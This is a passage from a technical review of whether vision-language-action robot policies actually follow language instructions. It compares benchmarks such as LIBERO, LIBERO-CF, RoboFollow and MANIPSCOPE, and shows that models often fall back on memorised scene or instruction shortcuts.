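| Shape | 59% | 40% |
| Arrow direction | 47% | 26% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% |
| Weather icon | 62% | 32% |
| Public information sign | 62% | 24% |

Where its score drops most, OpenVLA does about as well as it would by guessing among three positions. Some of the gap could arise because one score is based on a movement and the other on a verbal answer. But the color score didn't change, and the movement was the same for every kind of board, so difficulty moving the carrot probably doesn't explain much. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that color recognition survived because color is useful for handling objects and common in robot data, while weather icons are neither.

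They also found signs of damage inside the network. The VLM's internal representations of the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife" formed separate clusters, but OpenVLA's overlapped. OpenVLA's attention to the named object was also more diffuse.

Some gaps in a VLA's understanding exist before robot training, though. Guo and colleagues asked the VLM inside π0.5 twenty questions about the objects, colors and positions in one of their scenes. It answered one correctly before any robot training, two after π0.5's general training and three after fine-tuning on the benchmark.

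Lost knowledge can explain why a robot goes to the wrong weather icon. But when a robot follows an instruction in one scene and disregards equally simple words in another, the relation between scenes and tasks in its training data is a more likely explanation.

### What robots do without an instruction

Researchers can train a policy normally and leave the instruction blank during testing, which shows how much that policy depends on it. They can also train a new policy without instructions, which shows how much of the benchmark can be solved from the other inputs.

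Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, used the first method after finding that rewording the instructions reduced success surprisingly little. They altered LIBERO in seven ways, including the camera position, the lighting and the wording of the instructions, and tested ten versions of VLAs. A language model rewrote the instructions to be longer and more conversational, or to describe an object by common knowledge instead of by name. The new wording lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points, the second-smallest drop of the seven. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points, compared with 37 when the camera moved and 60 when the arm started in a different pose.

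The models might have coped with the rewording because they understood language well, because they picked out a few keywords, or because they made little use of the instruction. Fei and colleagues doubted the keyword explanation because some rewrites replaced the keywords. They then left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in the Object suite hardly changed, whereas black images reduced it to nearly zero.

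They conclude that VLAs tend to ignore instructions completely, but their results don't support that as a general claim. Rewording the instructions alone lowered π0's score by 33 points and the original OpenVLA's by 50, which wouldn't have happened if the models ignored the words.

Fang and colleagues ran the blank-instruction test on the official LIBERO versions of three VLAs. Lian and colleagues used the second method, training a VLA with a 4-billion-parameter VLM on all four suites without instructions. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds a variant in which π0 receives the same uninformative command, such as "do something", for every task. The table gives success rates in percent.

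| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Blank in test | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | Normal | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | Blank in test | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| π0 | Normal | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | Blank in test | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
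| π0 | "Do something" | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 | 26.3 |
| Lian and colleagues' VLA | Normal | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Lian and colleagues' VLA | None in training | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 | 71.4 |

The Goal results closely match the prediction from scene entropy. Three of the four models succeed in almost exactly one trial in ten, and π0 does worse. Smaller models follow the same pattern. In *TurboVLA* (2026), removing language reduced the average from 97.6% to 68.5%, with the largest drop in Goal. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), which tests a small policy that generates each movement in a single step, Goal was the only suite where success collapsed without language, falling to 8.8%. In the other suites, removing the readings of the arm's own position did far more damage than removing language, reducing success to 18.2% in Object and 2.0% in Long.

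Fei and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT's success fell significantly only in Long, which conflicts with Fang and colleagues' finding that the same model's success collapsed in Goal. The second finding is more plausible because Goal's tasks share a scene.

Lian and colleagues also trained policies without instructions for two other benchmarks. On 24 simulated household tasks from one of them, RoboCasa, the policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for one trained with instructions. The instructions added only about 3 percentage points, even though both policies failed more than half the time. A low success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a benchmark tests instruction following.

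In their other experiment, Lian and colleagues used BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large sets of real robot recordings with more varied scenes. The policy trained without instructions ended training with an error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the one trained with them. They call these errors comparable, although the first is more than 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, which simulates real robot setups, the policy without instructions failed almost every trial.

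They present this as a visual shortcut that fails in unfamiliar surroundings. But a normally trained policy of the same design reached 55.2% in the same simulator, so the new surroundings alone can't explain the failure. The instruction evidently helped a great deal once the training scenes were more varied.

RoboFollow provides the opposite case to LIBERO, because most of its tasks share a scene with 15 others. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on the 75 tasks and tested it in the training scenes, first with the normal instructions and then with empty ones:

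| Kind of task | Completed with instruction | Completed with empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 98.8% | 6.3% |
| Object properties | 100.0% | 9.4% |
| Routes and orientations | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Simple logic | 79.6% | 8.2% |

The spatial tasks all start from one scene with 16 possible tasks, and the 6.3% success rate is almost exactly the 1 in 16 expected if the robot did the same task every time or picked one at random. Without an instruction, π0.5 keeps more than half its usual success on LIBERO but almost none on these tasks, so its dependence on words varies with the data used for fine-tuning. But its performance dropped sharply when Guo and colleagues changed the layout or the instruction, so it may not fully understand the words even when it depends on them.

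### A task number in place of the sentence

LIBERO's first networks, which were much smaller than today's, performed as well with a task ID as with a full description. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a policy with only 0.09 billion parameters can also use task IDs to come close to today's best scores. The policy combines an image encoder with a small network that outputs movements. It has no language encoder and no earlier training on robot data. Instead of reading a sentence, it looks up a learned list of numbers for each task. If "turn on the stove" is task 4, for example, the policy learns what to do when it receives the numbers for task 4.

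This policy succeeded in 99.0% of trials in Spatial, 100% in Object, 98.8% in Goal and 92.4% in Long. It always knows which task to do, so these results don't show how it would perform with no instruction at all. The difference is clearest in Goal, where policies with no information about the task succeed in about 10% of trials. Supplying the missing 3.3 bits as a task number raises success to nearly 99%, within one percentage point of the best published result.

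The scores are somewhat inflated because Jiang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each suite and reported the version that did best on the test itself. The versions from the end of training averaged 95.1%, compared with 97.6% for the reported ones. This matters little for their purpose, which was only to test whether a policy without language understanding could reach such scores under the benchmark's rules.

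The same approach did much worse on some other benchmarks. On RoboTwin 2.0, which varies objects and backgrounds more, it reached about 60%, while the best published policy reached 96%. On RoboCasa it reached 18.8%, compared with 79.2%. The RoboCasa gap is not evidence about language, because Jiang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, so none of them needed an instruction. RoboCasa can be hard because of the vision and movement it requires, even though its instructions are largely redundant, as Lian and colleagues' result suggests.

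LIBERO nevertheless remains a standard measure of progress. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers that reported results on it in March 2026 alone. They found that the published scores were enough to prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of claimed records on LIBERO. A new record on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence even of better control.

### What a blank instruction can and cannot prove

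A policy that succeeds without an instruction didn't need one for that task, but it may still follow instructions when it receives them. OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2% in Object with a blank instruction. It could get that score if it never uses the words, or if it relies on the scene only when they are missing.

Failure when the instruction is blank is ambiguous too. The robot may lack information that only the instruction could provide, as in Goal, or the blank may disrupt a network that always received a sentence in training. Disruption probably affects π0, which succeeds in only 26.8% of Object trials with a blank instruction, although the other inputs were enough for Lian and colleagues' policy to succeed in 99.6%.

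Replacing the blank instruction with "do something" raises π0's success in Object to 43.4%, even though the command contains no information about the task. With the guidance method from *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, π0 reaches 96.2% in Object with the same command, but only 5.4% in Goal. The method can apparently restore a movement that π0 already associated with the scene, but it can't identify which of ten tasks was intended. π0's low average of 18.5% therefore doesn't directly measure how well it follows instructions.

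Fang and colleagues also recorded where π0.5 grasped over 50 trials with an empty instruction. The grasp positions clustered mainly around the object from the training task, so the arm had a default target and was not moving at random. But this only shows what the arm does by habit when it has no instruction to follow instead.

Fei and colleagues came closer to testing that competition. They changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce when the training task had been to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell to nearly zero, especially for OpenVLA-OFT, and the robots still tended to go for the original object.

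## Giving a different instruction in the same scene

When Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the robots had learned to pick up alphabet soup, they were running a counterfactual test. Unlike a blank instruction, a request for a different task shows whether the words or the habit has more influence on the robot's movement. The procedure has four steps:

1. Restore a scene from training, with the objects and the arm in their usual starting positions.
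2. Change the instruction to a different task, and change the success condition to match.
3. Check that the new task is feasible and that the instruction fits only one object or place.
4. Run the policy and record whether it does the new task, the old one, both or neither.

Checking feasibility takes the most care. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), which builds pairs of instructions for the same simulated scene, gives the example of replacing a red mug with another red object. The description may then fit two things, the arm may be unable to grasp the new object, or the program that checks for success may stop working. Its pipeline therefore starts from a list of requirements, such as a unique description and an object that the specified arm can grasp.

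### Contact and completion in LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues applied this procedure to LIBERO's scenes. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks in four suites, and each policy attempts every task 50 times:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only part of the background in training.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the one that the robot learned to pick up in that scene.
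- CF-Long (10 tasks) has longer tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) asks for objects that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. OOD stands for "out of distribution".

The researchers record whether the gripper touches the requested object and whether the robot completes the new task. They record the same two things for the task the robot originally learned in the scene. They call the rates for the new task "faithful" and those for the old task "biased". These are the averages over the four suites, in percent. X-VLA is a VLA with 0.9 billion parameters.

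| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the new task | Touched the old object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

The two contact rates can add up to more than 100% because the gripper may touch both objects in one trial. In CF-Long, π0.5 touched the requested object in 51.6% of trials and the old one in 58.4%, so it must have touched both in at least 10% of trials.

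OpenVLA-OFT had the highest ordinary LIBERO score of the three official models but did worst here. In CF-Object, it completed the old task in 97.6% of trials, even though it was instructed to do something else. Its success rate in LIBERO's Object suite with the normal instructions is 98.4%, so it did the old task almost as often when the instruction changed.

The instruction had more influence on π0.5. Fang and colleagues mapped its grasps in CF-Spatial and found that some clustered around the requested object and others around the old one. The averages also hide large differences between suites. X-VLA completed 47.6% of the new tasks in CF-Long but at most 4.4% in any other suite. π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of CF-Spatial trials, compared with 39.3% for π0.5, even though π0.5 performs better on ordinary LIBERO.

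A wrong choice doesn't always mean the robot went back to its old task. In one of Fang and colleagues' real-robot scenes, three identical cans of corn stood in different places, one on the table, one on a plate and one in a bowl. As with the cups, nearly all of π0.5's demonstrations showed one choice, the can on the table. Across 20 requests for the can on the plate or in the bowl, the arm never went for the can on the table. It did go for the wrong one of the other two cans seven times, which looks more like confusion about the words or the scene than a scene shortcut.

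### Objects, destinations and paraphrases

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) broke the problem down by which part of the instruction changes. They wrote 59 new tasks for unchanged LIBERO scenes and ran π0.5 on each 20 times. The model succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What changed | New tasks | Successful trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 38 | 223 of 760 | 29.3% |
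| Where to put it | 13 | 0 of 260 | 0.0% |
| Which of several similar objects to pick up | 5 | 11 of 100 | 11.0% |
| Opening a drawer instead of moving an object | 3 | 19 of 60 | 31.7% |

π0.5 never put an object in the new place. Hou and Zhao conclude that the model almost completely ignores words for destinations, but they measured only success, so we can't tell whether the robot put the objects in the old place, dropped them or never picked them up. Reporting biased rates, as LIBERO-CF does, would have helped.

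It also can't be true of π0.5 everywhere. LIBERO's Goal suite includes putting the bowl on the stove and putting it on the cabinet as separate tasks, and π0.5 completes nearly all of the Goal tasks. It can evidently use a destination to choose between tasks learned in the same scene, but it didn't transfer this ability to scenes where every demonstration had ended at the same place.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even more drastic collapse. It changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings in LIBERO. In one test, an instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket was replaced with "xxx" or a string of random letters, and the arm made nearly the same movement as before. This is a demonstration on one task, but it fits Fei and colleagues' suspicion that robots can cope with reworded instructions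 because they make little use of them.

When the task changed, scores fell almost to zero. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reprints a breakdown by suite in which π0 never succeeds and π0.5 succeeds in 1% or 2% of trials. The paper's own newer policy succeeds in 31% to 58%.

The near-zero scores probably exaggerate the problem, though. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that the result depends on which instruction the tester gives the policy. On changed tasks, π0.5 averages 0.01 on the public leaderboard but 0.26 in an independent re-evaluation that took each instruction from the file defining the changed task, as Singh and Kanjilal's own tests did. The formula for a task change in *LIBERO-PRO* keeps the original instruction and changes only the success condition. This may just be loose notation, but a robot given the original instruction would fail by obeying it. The higher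 figure is also much closer to π0.5's 21.4% success rate on LangGap's new tasks.

LIBERO-PRO's overall score can hide failures when the task changes, because it averages those tests with easier ones. According to Singh and Kanjilal, OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall but solves none of the tests in which the objects move or the task changes.

A successor, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), tests 17 policies under 42 kinds of change, some of them made mid-trial. People checked every altered task in six rounds, which makes failures caused by a broken test less likely. But the language changes only restate the original task. π0.5 succeeds in 93.3% of trials with restated instructions, the same rate as without any change. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 94.6%, but LIBERO-CF shows that this score is a poor predictor of how it responds to a different request.

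### When training made the words necessary

RoboFollow, from Guo and colleagues, uses demonstrations that make the instruction necessary, unlike most of LIBERO's. It tests what a robot has learned from them at four levels:

- L0 repeats the instructions and layouts from training.
- L1 keeps the instruction but swaps some of the objects.
- L2 keeps the layout but combines familiar words in a new way.
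- L3 changes both.

Suppose the robot has learned to pick up "the block to the right of the red ball". In L1, the red and green balls trade places, so the same instruction now refers to a different block. In L2, nothing moves, but the instruction asks for "the block to the left of the red cylinder". "Left" and "red cylinder" both appeared in training, but not in this combination.

Guo and colleagues score each stage of a task twice. The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place or route, and the execution score measures whether it completes that stage. For full marks, the robot must also refrain from starting anything else after it has finished. They fine-tuned nine models on the same 3,750 demonstrations. Motus and FastWAM are world-action models and the other seven are VLAs. These are the intent scores for spatial relations, in percent:

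| Model | L0: as in training | L1: objects swapped | L2: new words | L3: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| π0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 |
| ACoT-VLA | 100.0 | 8.7 | 60.9 | 48.0 |
| FastWAM | 83.1 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 41.9 |
| LingBot-VLA | 80.9 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 46.4 |
| X-VLA | 76.7 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 45.7 |
| Motus | 73.4 | 11.3 | 26.9 | 29.8 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
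| OpenVLA-OFT | 9.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The largest drops are in L1, where π0 falls from 98.2% to 0.0% and π0.5 from 99.1% to 45.5%. The instruction is the same as in training, so these drops point to an instruction shortcut, in which the model goes to the place it associates with the instruction even though that place is no longer right. In L2, where only the words change, π0.5 still goes for the right block more than half the time, while π0 almost never does.

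L2 tests something different from LIBERO-CF, however. In Guo and colleagues' example, the new description refers to the same block that the robot had learned to pick up under the old one. The robot learned 16 tasks in the scene, so it has to work out which of them the new combination of words calls for, rather than resist a dominant habit. A low L2 score therefore shows that the robot relies on familiar sentences, but it may still use the instruction a great deal.

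Poor physical execution explains little of π0.5's drop. Its execution score for spatial relations in L2 is also 58.0%, so it nearly always completed the stages in which it made the right choice. Intent scores also fall for object properties such as color, size and shape, from 100.0% in L0 to 32.4% in L2 for π0.5 and from 95.6% to 36.3% for π0.

OpenVLA-OFT fails differently. Even with the instructions and layouts it saw in training, it completes only 6.3% of the spatial tasks, the same as π0.5 with an empty instruction. The model probably never learned to use these instructions, even though they would have helped it predict the actions in its training data.

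Guo and colleagues also ran a small pilot with π0.5 on a real robot. The robot succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with eight instructions from training and in 6 of 40 with eight new ones. The comparison is loose because the two sets contain different tasks. The new set has more simple pick-ups and fewer stacking tasks, which should have made it easier, but even among pick-ups success fell from 14 of 20 to 6 of 30. Some of the objects may have been harder to grasp than others, though. All six successes with new instructions came from two of them, "the blue cube" and "the larger blue object". In one failure, the robot tried to pick up the blue cube when it had been told to pick up the red one.

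In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report the clearest evidence that a new instruction can redirect a VLA. Each of their scenes contains several objects that the robot could pick up, and each object is the target about equally often in the training data. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations per kind of task, then tested it in 100 new scenes with six objects from different categories. With the original instruction, the arm reached the requested object in 74% of trials and lifted it in 48%. When they named another object in the same scene, the arm reached that one in 72% and lifted it in 53%.

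This is a much easier request than RoboFollow's, since a single noun identifies the object. When the scene contained two objects of the same kind and the instruction distinguished them by a spatial relation, such as "left of", π0.5 reached the right one in only 46% of trials. The best of the four models did so in 51%, while choosing at random would give 50%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried three instructions that had no correct answer: an empty one, one that asked for an "object", and one that named something not in the scene. The arm reached for an object in 99% or 100% of these trials and lifted one in about two thirds of them. So the instruction strongly influenced which object π0.5 picked up, but had very little effect on whether it picked one up.

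### Could the robot have done the new task?

A robot may fail at a new task because it lacks the skill. Scoring contact with the object separately from task completion only partly rules this out, because a robot that has never moved toward an object may also have trouble reaching it.

Fang and colleagues tested this by removing the originally trained object from the CF-Spatial scenes. The instructions and the requested objects stayed the same.

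| Model | Touched the requested object, old object present | Old object removed | Completed the new task, old object present | Old object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the old object doubled success on average, so the policies often had the skill for the new task and failed because that object was there. This doesn't prove that they understood the instruction after the removal, because an arm that reaches for anything graspable will also find the right object more often with one fewer on the table. Missing skill still matters too, since π0 touched the requested object in 92.7% of these trials but finished the task in only 51.1%.

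For LangGap, Hou and Zhao checked in the simulator that the arm can grasp each object and reach each destination, and that the program can detect success. This rules out impossible tasks, but it doesn't show that π0.5 had learned the movements. When they asked for a ramekin or a box of cookies instead of a bowl in the Spatial scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 160 trials. When they asked for a different grocery item in the Object scenes, it succeeded in 166 of 440. The robot had practiced picking up groceries in training, but ramekins and cookies had mostly served as landmarks for finding the right bowl. Some of LangGap's 72-point drop may therefore come from missing skill.

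RoboFollow has a stronger control because its training data includes every movement the tests require. InstructMove trains the robot on the same kinds of task it is tested on, and scores reaching separately from lifting. GR00T N1.7, for example, reached the right category of object in 76% of trials but lifted it in only 17%, so its low lifting rate is mostly a problem with grasping.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MANIPSCOPE*, went furthest in ruling out other explanations. They tested twelve policies trained on the ordinary demonstrations of RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots. Each of its block tasks always has the same goal, so the instruction is never needed to tell one block from another. Li and colleagues built new scenes in which the instruction is needed. They then reused each starting state once for every candidate object, with an instruction specifying that object.

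A starting state counts as a success only if the robot makes the right choice under every instruction, so a robot that always picks the same object can't pass. Scoring pairs of photos in VQA v2 follows the same idea. With two candidates, a robot choosing at random would get both instructions right a quarter of the time. Over all ten scenes in the test, random choice would succeed in 16% of the starting states.

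Li and colleagues left two policies out of the totals. One receives task names instead of instructions, and the other could hardly do the original RoboTwin tasks. The remaining ten followed every instruction in 39 of 1,000 starting states. They did worse than chance because in 68% of the states the robot moved the same object first whatever the instruction, compared with 33% for random choice. An agent run by GPT-6, which controlled the robot through software tools, followed every instruction in 44 of 50 states, so the requests were clear enough and the tasks were possible.

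A robot with a fixed preference can look competent when each scene has only one instruction. The policies succeeded in 77.0% of trials when asked for the smaller of two blocks, which they preferred anyway, but in only 1.2% when asked for the block on the plate, which they didn't prefer. In another experiment, the instruction asked for either a red or a blue object. Motus, a world-action model, succeeded in 40% of individual trials but followed both instructions in only 1 of 40 matched pairs, while π0.5 did so in 29.

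The ten-scene test counts an object as chosen only if the robot moves it at least 5 cm, because a gripper can brush against something by accident. In a separate set of trials, Li and colleagues found 21 in which the robot first touched a wrong object but still succeeded. In 15 of them, that object moved less than 5 cm. LIBERO-CF counts any contact, so its contact rates probably include some accidental touches of both the old object and the new one.

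Li and colleagues then checked directly whether the policies lacked the necessary skills. Nine of the ten policies completed at least nine of the ten related RoboTwin tasks in 70% or more of trials. When the researchers excluded cases where a policy was bad at the related task, the policies still followed every instruction in only 3.1% of states.

Policies also often failed to follow instructions in scenes from training, so the new scenes weren't the cause. Li and colleagues asked for the blue block in two unmodified training tasks with colored blocks. Five of the six policies tested never moved it first in 100 combined trials, while π0.5 did so in 15 of 20. When eight policies were asked to pick up the largest block in a training task with blocks of different sizes, they moved it first in only 1 of 160 combined trials. In each case, the policies preferred the block handled first in the demonstrations.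 This fits a habit learned from the data, though the researchers didn't retrain any policy on demonstrations with a different order to confirm it.

Even these controls can't show whether a robot disregards the word "blue" or fails to find the blue block in the image. The training data also doesn't fully explain why some policies ignored colors. Two of the ten policies, π0.5 and LingBot-VA, learned from the same reported demonstrations as some that did. But in a scene with three colors, π0.5 followed every instruction in 6 of 10 starting states, and LingBot-VA did so in all 10.

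## Treating an instruction as a label for a remembered movement

A robot can react to every change in its instruction without ever looking for the object that the instruction names. Suppose the butter stood in the middle of the table in every demonstration of "pick up the butter". A policy could learn to find butter in the image, or it could learn to reach for the middle of the table whenever the instruction mentions butter. Both rules fit the demonstrations equally well. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, write them as

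$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid g(s,r(\ell))\big),\qquad \pi_{\text{lookup}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid k(\ell)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the movement. In the first formula, $r(\ell)$ is what the instruction refers to, and $g$ finds it in the scene. In the second, $k(\ell)$ is the trained instruction most similar to $\ell$, and the movement doesn't depend on the scene. The second formula is an idealized instruction shortcut. Real policies also use their cameras to guide the hand, but they can come close to this formula when choosing where to go.

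The instruction shortcut has a similar cause to the scene shortcut. When an instruction always goes with one place, the image adds no information about where to reach. Most of LIBERO allows both shortcuts, but the Goal suite allows only the instruction shortcut.

### Moving the object or changing the request

Zhang and colleagues separated the two shortcuts with five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite. In this suite's demonstrations, the object to pick up always stands in one of two places. The researchers call the place where it stands the object's training place. The same object can stand elsewhere as clutter in the scenes for other tasks.

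In one test, they swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction. In the other, they kept the scene and gave the trained instruction for a different object in it. They chose scenes in which that object was not at its own training place, so the three kinds of policy would go to three different places:

| Kind of policy | Object moved, same instruction | Same scene, different object requested |
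|---|---|---|
| Scene shortcut | The object's old place | The place of the scene's usual target |
| Instruction shortcut | The object's old place | The requested object's training place |
| Grounding in the image | The object's new place | Where the requested object stands now |

Moving the object shows whether a policy uses a shortcut, but only the changed request shows which one. These are the places where the gripper first closed, in numbers of trials:

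| Model | Trials per test | Object moved: old place | Object moved: on the object | New request: scene's usual target | New request: training place | New request: on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
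| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

When the object moved, the first five models went to its old place in 796 of 800 trials. When the request changed, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly followed the scene, while π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST (a variant of π0 that outputs movements as discrete tokens) mostly went to the remembered place that matched the words. Across all six models, the gripper first closed on the newly requested object in only 2 of 1,000 trials.

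π0.5 was the only model to reach moved objects, in 42 of 200 trials. In 14 of these, the object happened to stand at the training place of other tasks, so the arm may have gone there out of habit. The other 28 are better evidence that π0.5 can use the image to find what the instruction names. Its internal attention to the object's name also follows the moved object, which π0's does not.

The two training places also complicate the results of LIBERO-CF, the counterfactual benchmark from Fang and colleagues. If the requested object and the scene's usual target have the same training place, a policy with an instruction shortcut will pick up the usual target. LIBERO-CF would count this as a return to the old task, even though the policy chose the movement based on the new instruction. Some of the failures in its CF-Object suite could therefore result from instruction shortcuts.

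The Object suite is an extreme case. When objects moved in the full suites, π0.5 reached the requested one in 22.0% of trials in Object, 75.8% in Goal and 90.0% in Spatial. Most other VLAs also do badly on LIBERO-PRO's test with swapped positions. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared their method with eight others, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 12.4%.

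How far an object has moved also matters. Zhang and colleagues moved the bowl, cream cheese or wine bottle in Goal scenes and left its old place empty. π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those that had moved farther. For π0, the rates were 42.5%, 0% and 0%. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA never exceeded 5% at any distance.

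Zhang and colleagues suggest that the π models first head for the familiar place and then use nearby visual feedback to adjust. This would explain why the models find objects that have moved only a little. A test with small displacements can therefore make a policy appear to search for the object when it only makes a small adjustment near the familiar place.

### What the arm does instead

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by watching what robots did when they failed. They first divided LIBERO-PRO's changes into those that leave the required movement the same, such as new wording, and those that require a different one. These are average success rates over the four suites, in percent:

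| Change | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 93 |
| Reworded instruction | 96 | 92 |
| Different-looking objects | 87 | 77 |
| Swapped positions | 27 | 1 |
| Different task | 26 | 20 |

They had to fix a mistake in LIBERO-PRO before they could get these numbers. Its released code took the instruction from the file name, which still contained the original wording, so the robot received the old instruction while the simulator scored the new task. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the problem, and Singh and Kanjilal's comparison of scores also pointed to it.

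The same mistake affected the test of reworded instructions. Anyone who ran the released code unchanged gave the policy the original sentence, so a high score didn't show whether it could handle new wording. With the correct sentences, π0.5 still does well on these rewordings, but it does badly on changed tasks even though they are feasible. In the Object suite, a scripted program that knew the objects' positions completed 90 of 100, while π0.5 succeeded in 11%.

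Chen and colleagues then made more targeted changes to the instructions and scenes, and an annotator classified 381 videos of π0.5:

- In 200 (52%), the robot did the scene's original task.
- In 59 (15%), it did a different task from its training.
- In 5 (1%), it combined pieces of several tasks.
- In 101 (27%), it did what the change required, or nearly so.
- In 16 (4%), it did nothing coherent.

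A second annotator classified 117 of the videos and agreed in 91% of cases on whether the robot had fallen back on familiar behavior. The overall percentages depend on which changes the researchers chose to include, so the individual tests are more informative.

When several parts of an instruction in Goal changed at once, the robot did a different trained task in 21 of 30 trials, so the wording triggered a learned movement, but the wrong one. In Spatial, the robot put the bowl in the original place in all 30 trials, although the instruction named a new destination. The robot may also have gone to the original place in Hou and Zhao's LangGap trials with new destinations, but they recorded only whether it succeeded.

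In Object, the researchers tested the choice of object separately from the movement toward it. When they shifted the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 trials. When they instead swapped the target with another object, the arm still went to the target's original place in 25 of 30. When they combined the two changes, putting the wrong object 10 cm to one side of the usual place, the arm adjusted to the shift and picked up the wrong object in all nine trials. The arm was using the image to guide its movement rather than replaying fixed coordinates, but it didn't use the image to check which object it was picking up.

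The contrast between wording and position also appeared on a real robot arm. Chen and colleagues trained a policy on 400 demonstrations in a single layout. It succeeded in all 40 trials in that layout and in 19 of 20 with reworded instructions, but in only 3 of 40 when the target was in a new position.

### When "cream cheese" means the middle of the table

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, showed that the name of an object can matter very little. Five of the ten Object tasks have their target in the center of the scene, and the other five have it in the top right corner. Li replaced the ten instructions with two, giving the robot "pick up the cream cheese" whenever the target was in the center and "pick up the alphabet soup" whenever it was in the corner.

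Most of these instructions named the wrong object, yet the robots still picked up the original targets. π0 succeeded in 94% of trials, π0-FAST in 86%, OpenVLA-OFT in 99% and UniVLA in 90%. When Li moved the targets anywhere other than the center or the corner, all four models scored zero. The arm went to the old place, picked up whatever was there and put it in the basket.

The test with two instructions doesn't distinguish between the shortcuts, because the scene and the wrong instruction both send the robot to the same place. OpenVLA-OFT can do these tasks without an instruction, but π0 succeeded in only 28% of Object trials when Li left the instruction blank. π0 apparently needed a familiar sentence associated with the right place, even if the sentence named the wrong object. A blank instruction might simply disrupt π0, but its response to changed requests in Zhang and colleagues' experiment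 also supports the familiar-sentence explanation.

Li also tested whether robots could combine parts of movements they already knew. LIBERO has demonstrations of putting the cream cheese in the bowl and of putting the bowl on top of the cabinet, but none of putting the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. On 20 such combinations, π0 succeeded in 9% of trials and the other three models in 1% to 21%.

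π0 did much better when Li gave it two familiar instructions in sequence, starting with the one for the task that had the right pick-up place and switching halfway to the one with the right destination. Success rose to 69%, although neither instruction described the whole task. Li then averaged π0's internal states for each familiar instruction and gradually shifted from one average to the other during the movement, which raised success to 83%. π0 could therefore make most of the movements but couldn't combine them when given a new instruction. Switching instructions also raised π0-FAST's success from 15% to 35%, but it lowered UniVLA's from 21% to 2% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 1% to 0%.

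Some of these tasks put a new object in a familiar place. In one, orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been in training, and the wine bottle stood where the cream cheese had been. When π0 used the internal states and word representations for the wine bottle task, it went for the orange juice, although the wine bottle was within reach.

### How much one word can matter

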